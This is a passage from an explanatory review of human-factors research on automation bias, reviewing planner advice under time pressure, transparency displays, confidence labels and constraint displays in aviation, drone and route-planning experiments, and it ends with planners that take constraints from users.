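These participants were instructed both to avoid hazards and to arrive on time, so they didn't have to discover that something was missing. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether people could repair a plan, whereas the pilots facing the Texas storms first had to notice the omission.

People were also reluctant to change the full planner's route, even when they could have improved it significantly. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much time they have. Suppose a planner's routes are good 90% of the time, while a person working alone finds a good route 50% of the time in 20 seconds and 95% of the time in two minutes. Someone with 20 seconds should usually take the planner's route, but someone with two minutes would do slightly better working alone.

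Márquez reports one exception to the general pattern: when the time limit was around one minute, people did worse the more help they had. Perhaps they had enough time to find a better route themselves but stayed with the computer's. The reversal could also be chance, since it appeared at only one of the six time limits tested.

### What levels of automation leave out

Engineers often describe a computer's role by its level of automation. On a widely used ten-level scale that Márquez reproduces, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action, and by level 10 the computer ignores the person.

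The three planners that Johnson and colleagues tested each suggested a single route, so they all belong at level 4, but the partial planners led to more errors than the full one. The scale describes who proposes and who decides, but not how much of the problem the proposal covers, so two systems at the same level can leave very different work to the reviewer. Márquez similarly objects that the scale omits how a computer could help a person analyze the problem.

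Márquez ran two experiments in which people planned paths across lunar terrain. Computer-generated paths led to better results overall, but also to automation bias and less awareness of the situation. People who built their own paths often moved part of a path to see how its cost changed, and more of this testing was associated with smaller errors. People didn't do this when the computer generated the path. This could partly explain why people are reluctant to change a suggested route, because without moving waypoints they don't learn whether a change would improve it.

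### Asking for help when the orders change

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues let participants decide how much help they got, whereas the researchers in the replanning experiment decided for them. The 16 participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants were also supposed to favor high-priority missions, missiles with a good chance of hitting the target, and ships that were due back in port soon.

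Participants could click a button to get a plan from an automated planner. Its plans always met the equipment requirements but accounted for only some of the preferences. During training, the researchers told participants that the plans would be valid but probably not the best. In one of the two scenarios, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving participants 90 seconds to replan.

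Time pressure doubled the odds that participants used the planner more (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half of them would have used it with plenty of time, about two-thirds would use it under pressure. The quality of their plans didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect quality, or that using the planner more made up for it.

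Some participants refused to use the planner because they knew its plans weren't the best and thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that these people coped worst with the new orders. Others said afterward that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario ran the planner after the orders changed, then altered a pair of missile assignments. That is a sensible way to use a partial planner, but one person's success doesn't show that it would work for most people.

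Time pressure can improve decisions if the automated aid is usually right. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that hurried people relied more on an automated aid when looking for targets in a simulated drone task. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller with a similar result. People who had enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as it did.

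Suppose an aid answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. An unhurried person overrules it 15 times, correcting three of its mistakes and spoiling 12 of its right answers, and gets 86 right. A hurried person overrules it only twice, correcting one mistake and spoiling one right answer, and gets 95 right. The hurried person scores higher because they reject fewer right answers, but they also catch fewer mistakes. If those mistakes are routes into a storm, the hurried person's decisions may be worse despite the higher score.

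### Landing a damaged airliner

Chen and Pritchett (2001) tested a planner for in-flight emergencies, when a crew must plan a landing in a plane that is damaged or on fire. The planner stored a plan as a list of actions, such as "descend to 8,000 feet", and simulated the flight that would result. Twelve airline pilots each had 15 minutes to plan an approach and then flew it in a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) gives a detailed account.

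Each pilot flew six emergencies, two with each of three sets of tools. The first set had only paper charts and a manual flight calculator. The second added a basic planner that predicted the results of any plan the pilot typed in. The third added a planner that opened with a complete plan, which the pilot could accept, change or delete.

Pilots took longer to land with the basic planner than with either of the other sets of tools, and they found planning more work. Like a critiquing system, the basic planner left the planning to the pilot and helped only to evaluate the result. The problem may have been the keyboard, which pilots found cumbersome, rather than this division of labor. Still, having to type in a plan before getting any help is a drawback in an emergency. Pilots landed no faster with the planner that supplied a plan than with paper charts. They strongly preferred that planner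 to the basic one, but only weakly preferred it to the charts.

The planner's routes kept to every published speed limit, but pilots didn't always want to. When the emergency was smoke, a fire or a sick passenger, they exceeded the speed limits for the wing flaps and landing gear more often than when the plane was damaged. Several said that going slightly over was acceptable because the limits probably included a margin of about 10 knots. The planner's model had the right limits but couldn't represent how a fire on board changed the pilots' willingness to break them.

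But the pilots' judgment wasn't always better than the published rules. Some exceeded even the limits they had set themselves. In six of the 72 flights, the pilot failed to line up properly with the runway, and four of those failures involved very steep descents in urgent emergencies. None of those four pilots was following a plan in the computer. A pilot who overrides a planner to save time may have to circle back for another approach.

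The researchers then added a seventh flight in which damage made it harder for the plane to turn left, but the planner's model had this backwards. The planner therefore predicted the wrong path, and any plan it supplied was wrong too. Eight pilots had one of the two planners, and four followed its plan. Three of those four overshot the radio beam that guides planes to the runway, compared with two of the eight pilots who followed no computer plan. Following the planner added about three minutes and 12 nautical miles to the flight.

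These numbers are too small to show much. Fisher's exact test on three out of four against two out of eight gives *p* ≈ 0.22, and the pilots chose for themselves whether to follow the plan. We also can't count the other four pilots as having caught the error, because a pilot who habitually ignores the planner will avoid its bad plans without noticing anything wrong with them. Pilots in the earlier flights had declined to follow even sound plans, partly because they didn't know how the computer had produced them.

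Kalambi, Pritchett and colleagues found that systems able to generate a flight plan automatically had no significant effect on pilots' replanning (*In-flight planning and intelligent pilot aids for emergencies and non-nominal flight conditions*). The emergency itself had a significant effect on how far pilots flew. This fits Layton and colleagues' earlier argument that a design's effects depend on the scenario.

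### Giving the reason for each action

If pilots don't know why the computer chose a plan, the computer could display its reasons. Pritchett and Ockerman (2016), in *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, asked pilots to evaluate emergency plans quickly. Some versions gave the reason for each critical action or emphasized which actions had to happen in a particular order.

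With the damaged 747, giving a reason could help the pilot catch the planner's mistake. "Turn left toward the runway" looks like an ordinary instruction, but adding "because the plane turns poorly to the right" gives the pilot a claim to check. A pilot who has felt the plane struggle to turn left will know that the planner's model of the damage is backward.

Pritchett and Ockerman found that reasons could improve "some aspects" of how pilots thought about a plan, which is a more modest result than finding that pilots caught more errors. An earlier conference abstract on the same approach reported that the added information improved pilots' reasoning, but that under time pressure they were still little better than chance at judging whether an emergency plan was accurate.

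The reasons a planner gives are also limited to what is in its model. They can reveal a false assumption about the damage, but not a runway closure that is missing from the model. Later experiments tested other ways of showing reviewers how a planner reached its answer.

### False prompts and missed warnings

In the best-known experiment on automation bias from this period, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor a simple simulated cockpit, a task that involved no planning. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in a little over an hour.

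Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers said the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, so students could make errors of omission. On six others, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, so anyone who followed it made an error of commission.

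Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the false instructions. All but one followed at least one, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

General distrust of the aid didn't stop students from following most of its false instructions, even with accurate gauges on the same screen. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

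The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled properly and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 it didn't. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful when it failed on a fraction *f* of events such that

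0.13 × (1 − *f*) = 0.52 × *f*,

which gives *f* = 20%. This treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it would greatly overstate how many failures were tolerable if they happened on the events that mattered most.

Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote afterward that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

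Twelve Army helicopter pilots did somewhat better in another simulation that Pritchett reports. One engine was losing power, but an experimental display showed the other engine as the faulty one, with instructions to shut it down. Four pilots did so and crashed. Five ignored the display and followed the correct procedure. Two began to follow the display's instructions, saw that their instruments disagreed, and recovered. The last reduced power on the good engine, couldn't resolve the conflict, and landed. All 12 had handled a similar failure correctly earlier in the session, when the display was right.

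Skitka and colleagues also tested some remedies, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, a discouraging result for having dispatchers and pilots review each other's routes. But the second student was also busy with multiplication problems, and both students saw the same screen, so a dispatcher who has different information from the pilot might be more useful.

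Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction also had no significant effect, nor did telling students that they must check. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on omissions. The trained students may have checked the gauges more often, or they may have become less willing to follow the aid. The researchers would have to compare how often each group ignored correct instructions to tell which.

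### Malfunctions and missing constraints

A person can catch a false engine alert by reading an instrument already in front of them that contradicts it. When a planner omits a constraint, the reviewer may have nothing that contradicts its suggestion, as with the turbulence display for the route between the Texas storms.

| Experiment | What was wrong with the advice | How a person could find out |
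|---|---|---|
| Replanning in 20 to 125 seconds | Partial planners omitted hazards or timing | The instructions and the map |
| Matching missiles to missions | The planner omitted some preferences | The training and the instructions |
| Landing in a hurry | Plans treated speed limits as fixed | The pilot's own priorities |
| Landing with the wrong damage model | The planner had the damage backward | How the plane turned |
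| Monitoring gauges | False instructions and missed events | Accurate gauges and map |
| False engine alerts | Wrong diagnosis | Other instruments |

The first three concern things missing from a planner's model, and the last two are malfunctions. The damaged 747 has features of both. The planner may have searched correctly using false information, and Márquez counts incorrect models as a source of brittleness along with incomplete ones. But the pilot's task was closer to catching a malfunction, because the plane's behavior would contradict the prediction.

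Students followed 65% of false instructions even though the correct information was on the screen. They had to respond to an event about every 40 seconds while steering, so this is good evidence that people fail to cross-check under those conditions. It can't be used to estimate how often people approve a plan with a missing constraint, and it doesn't show that reviewers do even worse when the correct information isn't displayed. Six of the ten pilots who automatically received the poor Texas route rejected it, even though no instrument contradicted it, but they were experts considering one route without a deadline.

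None of these experiments directly measured how often hurried people notice an omission that nobody has told them about. Johnson and colleagues told participants about both hazards and timing, and Boussemart and colleagues warned theirs that the planner's solutions were probably not the best. Researchers could test this directly by giving pilots the Texas case with either 30 seconds or ten minutes to decide, and adding an equally hurried group that gets no suggestion. Without that last group, they couldn't tell whether a hurried pilot chose the gap because of the planner or because there wasn't time to find another route.

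## Showing reviewers what the planner did and did not consider

A reviewer might catch more poor plans if the screen showed how the planner arrived at them. Engineers call this transparency, which means showing what a system is doing, why, and how sure it is. Since about 2014, researchers have often tested transparency with a task in which a computer proposes two plans for drones or other uncrewed vehicles and marks one as better, and a person chooses between them.

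Many of these experiments divide transparency into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's goals and proposed action, Level 2 the reasoning behind the proposal, and Level 3 the projected outcome and its uncertainty (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*). A higher-level display usually includes everything from the lower levels. A van driver's planner might show the following.

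| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal and the plan | Take the bridge to reach the hospital as soon as possible |
| 2 | The reasoning | The bridge takes 12 minutes and the ring road takes 19 |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | Arrival at 10:12, or as late as 10:16 in heavy traffic |

Everything on the display could accurately describe the planner's calculation, and a driver could still read all of it without learning that the council has closed the bridge. The display shows the uncertainty about traffic because traffic is in the planner's model. Both the plan and the display leave out the chance of a closure because the model does not include closures.

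### When the planner lacks the latest orders

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants act as operators of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a computer agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Participants did three blocks of eight missions, one at each level of transparency. In three of the eight missions in each block, the preferred plan was wrong because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

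The agent was therefore wrong for much the same reason as a brittle planner. Participants still made better decisions at the higher levels of transparency, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

For example, suppose the commander orders that a vehicle arrive unseen, but the agent prefers a noisy drone. At Level 1, the operator sees only this preference. At Level 2, the operator also sees that the agent chose the drone for its speed. This reason doesn't mention the commander's order, but an operator who has read the order can see that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

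The operator in this example has an easier job than the pilots facing the Texas storms, because the operator has just read the missing information, while the pilots had to remember for themselves that forecasts can be wrong. An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight also gives people plenty of reason to check its advice, but an airline would soon abandon a planner that failed so often.

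*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes another study in which greater transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. A similar experiment replicated the result. Later work has repeatedly confirmed the increase in correct proposals accepted, but not the increase in incorrect proposals rejected.

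### Accepting more good advice without catching more bad advice

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a series of these experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot them. The relative importance of these measures changed between missions. Conditions such as rain could also affect a vehicle if they were on its path.

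A decision aid recommended one vehicle. A quarter of its recommendations were wrong because it omitted a relevant condition, miscalculated the condition's effect, or both. During training, the researchers told students that the aid was only reasonably reliable, and after each mission students learned whether it had been right.

The low-transparency display showed only how much importance the aid gave each measure. The high-transparency display added graphs of the aid's calculations. If the aid had taken rain into account, a rain symbol appeared above the vehicle's bar, along with the amount the aid had added or subtracted. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map. A student could catch the omission by comparing the graph with the map.

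The table shows the results per 100 missions for the 64 students who received no information about the aid's confidence.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 75) | 64 | 68 |
| Incorrect advice rejected (of 25) | 18 | 18 |
| Catch rate | 72% | 73% |
| False rejection rate | 15% | 9% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

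Transparency reduced these students' false rejections. It had no significant effect on their catch rate, although the graphs gave them a direct way to find what the aid had left out.

Signal detection theory helps explain this. Students became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but they also became more inclined to agree with the aid. The group's average rates imply that the first change alone would have raised the catch rate to about 77% and lowered the false rejection rate to about 11%. The greater inclination to agree cancelled nearly all of the improvement in the catch rate and reduced false rejections further.

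The students did 20 practice missions without the aid and got 84% of them right. With the aid and the high-transparency display, they got about 87% right overall, but only 73% when the advice was wrong. Bad advice may have led them to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. This comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and may have differed in difficulty.

Reviewers may check less when a system explains its advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found that transparency made people verify the advice less often without making their decisions more accurate. Tatasciore describes an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency lowered the catch rate and made people worse at telling good advice from bad. A detailed explanation can make advice look well founded to someone who doesn't check the details.

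How often the system fails also affects how much people check. In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People using the less reliable aid tended to reject too much correct advice, but greater transparency removed this tendency. Those using the more reliable aid tended to accept its occasional bad advice, even when it was more transparent. It is sensible to spend less effort checking a system that is usually right, but a display can't help people who don't examine it. Greater transparency may therefore do little to help reviewers catch the errors of a planner that is right 99% of the time.

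Tatasciore and Loft varied both transparency and time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. More transparency again helped people tell correct from incorrect advice, but mostly because they accepted more correct advice.

The group has also tried to make people use the displays more carefully. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants received a message to take their time and check the display if their trust in the aid seemed inappropriate. The message didn't improve their decisions, just as adding the word "Verify" hadn't helped the students in the simulated cockpit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much transparency they wanted, but this was no better than giving everyone the same amount. Raising the risk attached to a decision was more effective,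 and Loft and colleagues found that people then rejected more incorrect advice.

Most participants in the Australian experiments were students, who may be less knowledgeable or less motivated than professionals. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies that have generally found that transparency improves the performance of experts in nuclear plant control, ship navigation and other fields. But the students' results show that overall performance can improve without a higher catch rate.

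### Taking away the recommendation

All these displays came with a recommendation, so people might have been using the extra information mainly to confirm it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the information from that of the recommendation by having each of 142 students do 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The students did the same vehicle task with no, medium or high additional information, and those who received any also had to judge whether it was accurate. An error again meant that the system had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect.

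Students judged the information better when they had no recommendation. This supports the idea that early recommendations lead people to examine the situation less closely. In the flight-planning research, the evidence for that idea was mainly what pilots said aloud.

But students also chose the better vehicle more often, and more quickly, when they had a recommendation. The additional information improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. Without one, they apparently scrutinized the information more but didn't make better decisions. Removing recommendations to make people more critical may therefore lead to worse decisions overall.

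Whether to remove the recommendation, like whether to make pilots sketch their own routes, depends on how often plans are poor and how much harm the poor ones do. Nobody has shown that removing the recommendation helps people catch a factor missing from both the recommendation and the additional information.

### Confidence scores

The display could also show how likely the advice is to be right. In the 2024 experiment, the other 67 students saw each recommendation labeled with the aid's confidence, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and assigned them so that the percentages were true.

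The labels had no overall benefit. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more incorrect advice but also more correct advice, took longer and found the work harder. A high-transparency display didn't help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The labels were hard to use. In every 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labelled "somewhat confident", and 30 of those were correct. Accepting all 50 gave 30 correct decisions and rejecting all 50 gave 20, so students could benefit from the label only if it prompted them to find out which 20 were wrong.

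Tatasciore discusses an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had to deal with ice building up on their plane. Pilots who saw an automated aid's confidence scores were less likely to follow its bad advice. But when its confidence was low, the aid was right only 25% of the time, and some pilots did the opposite of whatever it advised. This gave them the correct answer three times out of four, but it also made them reject the advice when it was right.

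In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which used collision problems instead of vehicle missions, confidence estimates had no benefit either.

A real planner would have trouble matching even these scores. The researchers knew when the aid was wrong, so they could assign lower confidence to more of its errors, including those caused by overlooking a condition. A planner that calculates its own confidence has to use its own model. The flight-planning route finder, for example, would have given the route between the Texas storms the same confidence as a route through clear skies. A record of how past plans turned out could produce a better estimate, but only for situations similar to those in the record.

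### Recommending airports

NASA applied some of these ideas to planners that recommend where a plane should land. Its Emergency Landing Planner, developed between 2007 and 2012, was a cockpit aid for fires, damage and other serious emergencies. It ranked airports and routes using factors such as weather, distance, runway length, and the population near the airport. From 2013 to 2017, NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a version for people on the ground that also covered bad weather and sick passengers.

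In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues had four dispatchers and two pilots use the second planner. Each participant worked through two scenarios of about 50 minutes, monitoring about 40 aircraft. In one scenario, the display showed the reasons for each recommended diversion and the weight the planner gave each factor, and participants could change the weights. The researchers described the factors in words because pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading.

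All six participants preferred this version. Their average confidence that they had chosen an appropriate airport rose from 6.3 to 7.8. One thought no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

This is good evidence that these professionals wanted explanations, but the researchers didn't test how often participants rejected a poor recommendation. An explanation that made people equally more confident in good and poor diversions wouldn't help them tell the two apart. The preferred version also included an electronic checklist and other new tools, so the ratings can't show how much the explanations contributed.

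Being able to change the weights is useful when the planner has the right factors but the wrong priorities. A dispatcher with a seriously ill passenger can give more weight to distance, for example. It doesn't solve the problem of a missing factor. Suppose airport A scores 9 for weather and 7 for distance, while airport B scores 7 and 5. If the weights are *w* and *v*, A's lead over B is

(9*w* + 7*v*) − (7*w* + 5*v*) = 2*w* + 2*v*.

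This is positive for any positive weights, so the planner will always recommend A. If the only stairs at A that reach the plane's doors are broken, the dispatcher has to override the planner, because no choice of weights can account for the broken stairs.

Brandt and colleagues also listed issues they had not yet dealt with, including that "Airlines hate diverts". The planner helped people choose where to divert but did little to help them avoid diverting. A dispatcher could have a complete explanation of why airport A was better than airport B and still not know whether the plane should divert at all.

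### Checking truck routes

In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) measured how well people corrected a poor plan. They recruited 247 people online to assign delivery trucks to regions of a map. Each truck could cover only two or three neighboring regions, and the goal was to earn as much revenue as possible. In each of four scenarios, a different bot suggested routes, which the participant could revise. The bots' routes earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the possible revenue.

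Participants trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, so they had some idea of which suggestions were poor. But they did significantly worse with any of the three imperfect bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the bots' routes, starting from a poor suggestion and not changing it enough.

Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment had no group that planned routes without a suggestion. Participants would do better with the perfect bot even if suggestions didn't bias them, because they would only have to leave its plan alone, whereas they would have to improve on a poor one.

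The experiment also varied how much participants knew about the bots' method. Some received only the task instructions, while others also saw a written explanation, a flowchart or worked tables. People generally found the written explanation the easiest to understand and the flowchart the hardest. The researchers do not report whether any of these explanations helped people repair poor routes.

A general explanation might not help much here because it describes how a bot should choose routes, not where a particular set of routes went wrong. Participants could find the mistakes by checking the revenue figures in front of them. Those who said they were familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the bots more and performed worse. Their familiarity was self-rated, so this doesn't show that expertise is harmful, but it is another reason not to assume that people who feel knowledgeable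 will be better reviewers.

### Drawing the constraints

Another approach, called ecological interface design, is to show the reviewer the constraints on the problem instead of the planner's reasoning. For example, air traffic controllers must keep planes at least five nautical miles apart. One display shows all the headings and speeds available to a chosen plane. For each nearby aircraft, a triangle marks the headings and speeds that would bring the two planes too close together. If the computer advises a turn that falls inside a triangle, the controller can see that the advice is unsafe. The controller can also see which other turns would keep the planes far enough apart.

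The diagram needs accurate data. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, researchers simulated a plane that broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The diagram used the broadcast position, so it drew the plane's triangle in the wrong place and left a gap that looked safe but wasn't. The computer's advice relied on the same false position. The radar screen showed the plane's true position, so a participant could find the fault by noticing that the triangle didn't line up with any aircraft there.

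The 16 participants were students and staff who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. Half of them had a version that linked the two displays, so clicking on a triangle highlighted the matching aircraft and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The computer issued advice that took effect after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. When a position was false, three of every four pieces of advice were wrong.

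In the more complicated airspace, participants with the linked displays were better at identifying the fault (*p* = 0.046). They also rejected incorrect advice somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the links helped, because each group had only eight people and the study made many measurements.

The experiment also showed that counting only rejections may miss cases where participants caught bad advice. Participants could steer a plane only after the computer had given advice about it, and ten of the 16 used the advice mainly to gain control, often accepting it and then steering the plane themselves. Some may have recognized that the advice was wrong and repaired it, which should count toward the catch rate. Others misunderstood the fault and thought the advice was merely inefficient, so their repairs didn't solve the problem.

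An important advantage of a constraint display over an explanation of a single plan is that it shows the alternatives. A controller who remembers a storm to the north can immediately look for a safe turn to the south. But the display can draw only the constraints in its own model. If it has no storm data, the sky to the north will look open. Although the radar revealed the false position, there may be nothing on the screen to reveal a missing constraint.

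### Can a list show what is missing from it?

The main objection to transparency as a remedy for brittleness is that a planner can't display a factor missing from its model. Suppose two mornings differ only in whether the bridge is open. If the model leaves out closures, the planner receives the same input on both mornings, so its plan, reasons, projected arrival time and confidence score will also be the same. A driver who relies only on the display will reject the plan equally often on both mornings, so the catch rate will equal the false rejection rate and *d′* will be zero.

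This holds however detailed the display is. The driver can tell the two mornings apart only with information from elsewhere, such as the radio or their own memory. Transparency can help only by prompting the driver to use that information.

Defenders of transparency can reply that a good display helps experts notice what the planner left out. A short list of the factors the planner considered gives experts something to compare with their own list. A dispatcher who knows that forecasts can be wrong may see "distance, turbulence, precipitation" and notice that the planner hasn't allowed for forecast errors.

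This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how the list is written. If the entry is "weather" instead of "forecast precipitation", a dispatcher could easily assume it covers uncertainty. A long list takes longer to compare, and the dispatcher may stop once they see the factors they usually worry about. The list could also reassure people more than it alerts them, as the graphs seem to have done for the Australian students.

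Designers can help by listing the omissions they already know about. The flight-planning test bed could have displayed a permanent note that its routes assumed the forecast was correct, much as the blood-typing program warned about weaknesses in its own rules. But users might learn to ignore such a note if it appeared with every route.

The existing experiments provide only indirect evidence about such lists.

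| Experiment | What people could see | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots and the Texas storms | The limits behind the suggested route | Every pilot who automatically received the route also heard the limits |
| Mercado and colleagues | The agent's reasons and projected outcomes | Participants received more than a list, and had the missing information for that mission |
| Tatasciore | Symbols for the conditions the aid used | The missing condition was still on the map, and some errors were miscalculations |
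| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | The attributes the aid used | The aid's errors were not tests of a missing attribute |

The pilots' results are not encouraging. The limits they heard, no turbulence and no precipitation, were effectively a list of two factors. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the eastern route still chose it, but we don't know how many would have chosen it without hearing the list.

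*Transparent systems, opaque results* comes closest to testing a list by itself. Telling people which attributes the aid used made them follow its advice more often and perform better. But following advice more often could also lead people to accept more plans with something missing, so studies need to measure separately how often people catch these omissions.

None of these experiments isolates whether a list of considered factors helps an expert notice one that is absent. To test this, researchers could show dispatchers the same routes with or without a short list, changing nothing else on the screen. Some routes would be poor because of a factor the dispatchers knew about but the display didn't show. Others would be sound, so that the researchers could also measure false rejections. Afterward, the researchers would need to ask the dispatchers whether they had known about the missing factor,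 because a list can't remind people of something they never knew.

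## Asking people for missing constraints, from formal planners to language-model agents

In most of the experiments so far, people received a finished plan and had to accept it, reject it or repair it by hand. An alternative is to let people tell the planner what it is missing and have it search again. A driver who has heard that the bridge is shut would only have to report this, and the planner would find the best remaining route.

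### Planning with a model that is partly in doubt

Designers sometimes know where a planner's model is weak without knowing how to correct it. The model normally lists each action's preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and its effects. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) describes a system in which designers can also list possible preconditions and possible effects, each with a probability of being real.

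Each uncertain condition either holds or doesn't, so K of them produce 2<sup>K</sup> possible models. Ten uncertain conditions produce 1,024. A plan may reach its goal in some of these models and fail in others, and its robustness is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

*R*(plan) = the sum of *P*(M) over every model M in which the plan reaches the goal.

One of their examples is a plan with two actions. The first achieves the goal unless it turns out to need something that is missing at the start, in which case the second has a 50% chance of achieving it. If the designer thinks the first action has a 50% chance of having this requirement, the plan's robustness is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If the designer raises that chance to 90%, robustness falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

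In a longer example, robots load heavy containers onto a truck. The designer suspects that some manufacturers' robots can't lift them, and gives each manufacturer an independent 0.7 chance of having this fault. A plan that tries robots from *k* manufacturers therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Manufacturers tried | Chance that every robot fails | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
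| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A second robot from the same manufacturer does not make the plan more robust, because either both have the fault or neither does. Extra robots also make the plan longer. With five manufacturers available, the planner returned a 48-action plan for a required robustness of at least 30%, and a 66-action plan for at least 40%. The longer plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, because the planner ignored action costs. The planner took about nine minutes to find it, compared with four for the shorter plan.

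This method could have helped with the gap between two storms. If a designer had listed "the gap may close" as an uncertain condition with a 30% chance, the route through the gap would have been 70% robust and the route around both storms 100%. That difference would have favored the longer route.

But someone has to think of the gap closing before the planner can account for it. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the real world matches one of the 2<sup>K</sup> models. Suppose the truck in their example also has a 20% chance of breaking down, and nobody lists this. The planner will still give the two-manufacturer plan a robustness of 51%, although its true chance of success is 0.51 × 0.8, or about 41%.

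### Telling a drone planner about fog

A planner's user may learn something after its designers have finished work. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) tested whether users could pass on such knowledge without changing the planner's model. Their 24 participants came from backgrounds such as defense science and government, and more than half had a qualification in computer science.

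Each participant did six tasks in which several drones had to photograph vessels and visit friendly sites. A map showed the planner's proposed plan. The participant then read an "intelligence update" with information the planner didn't have, such as fog in part of the area or a vessel armed with missiles. They worked out a better plan by hand and wrote down, in ordinary language, what they would tell the planner to get it to produce that plan.

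The researchers translated these instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true over the course of a plan, with operators such as "always", "at some time" and "until". For example, "I want D2 to take photos of both targets" became a statement that, for each target, drone D2 has a photo of it at some time. The planner treated the statements as preferences and searched again.

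Telling the planner to avoid fog would have been useless, because it could not represent fog. Participants had to express the problem in terms the planner could use, for instance by telling it not to take photographs in certain squares of the map. A pilot could have dealt with the Texas storms in the same way, by telling the route finder not to pass Wichita Falls. But this works only if the planner has terms that can express the constraint. One pilot had valued a western route because it kept three airports within reach, and the route finder had no terms for that.

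The researchers scored the plans with a separate model that included the new information. A plan gained 20 points for each goal or preference it met and 10 for each preferred ordering it followed, and lost one point for each action. When an update gave no probability, they assumed 50%. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, shows how much of the possible improvement the participants' constraints achieved.

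| What the update revealed | Original plan | Replanned with constraints | Made by hand | Best possible | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 72 | 80.9 | 79.7 | 83 | 81% |
| One friendly and one armed target | 65 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 87 | 26% |
| A drone facing headwinds | 76 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 92 | 61% |
| A drone out of service, a friendly target | 63 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 68 | 86% |
| Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 70 | 34% |
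| Uncertain location of supplies | 70 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 80 | 69% |

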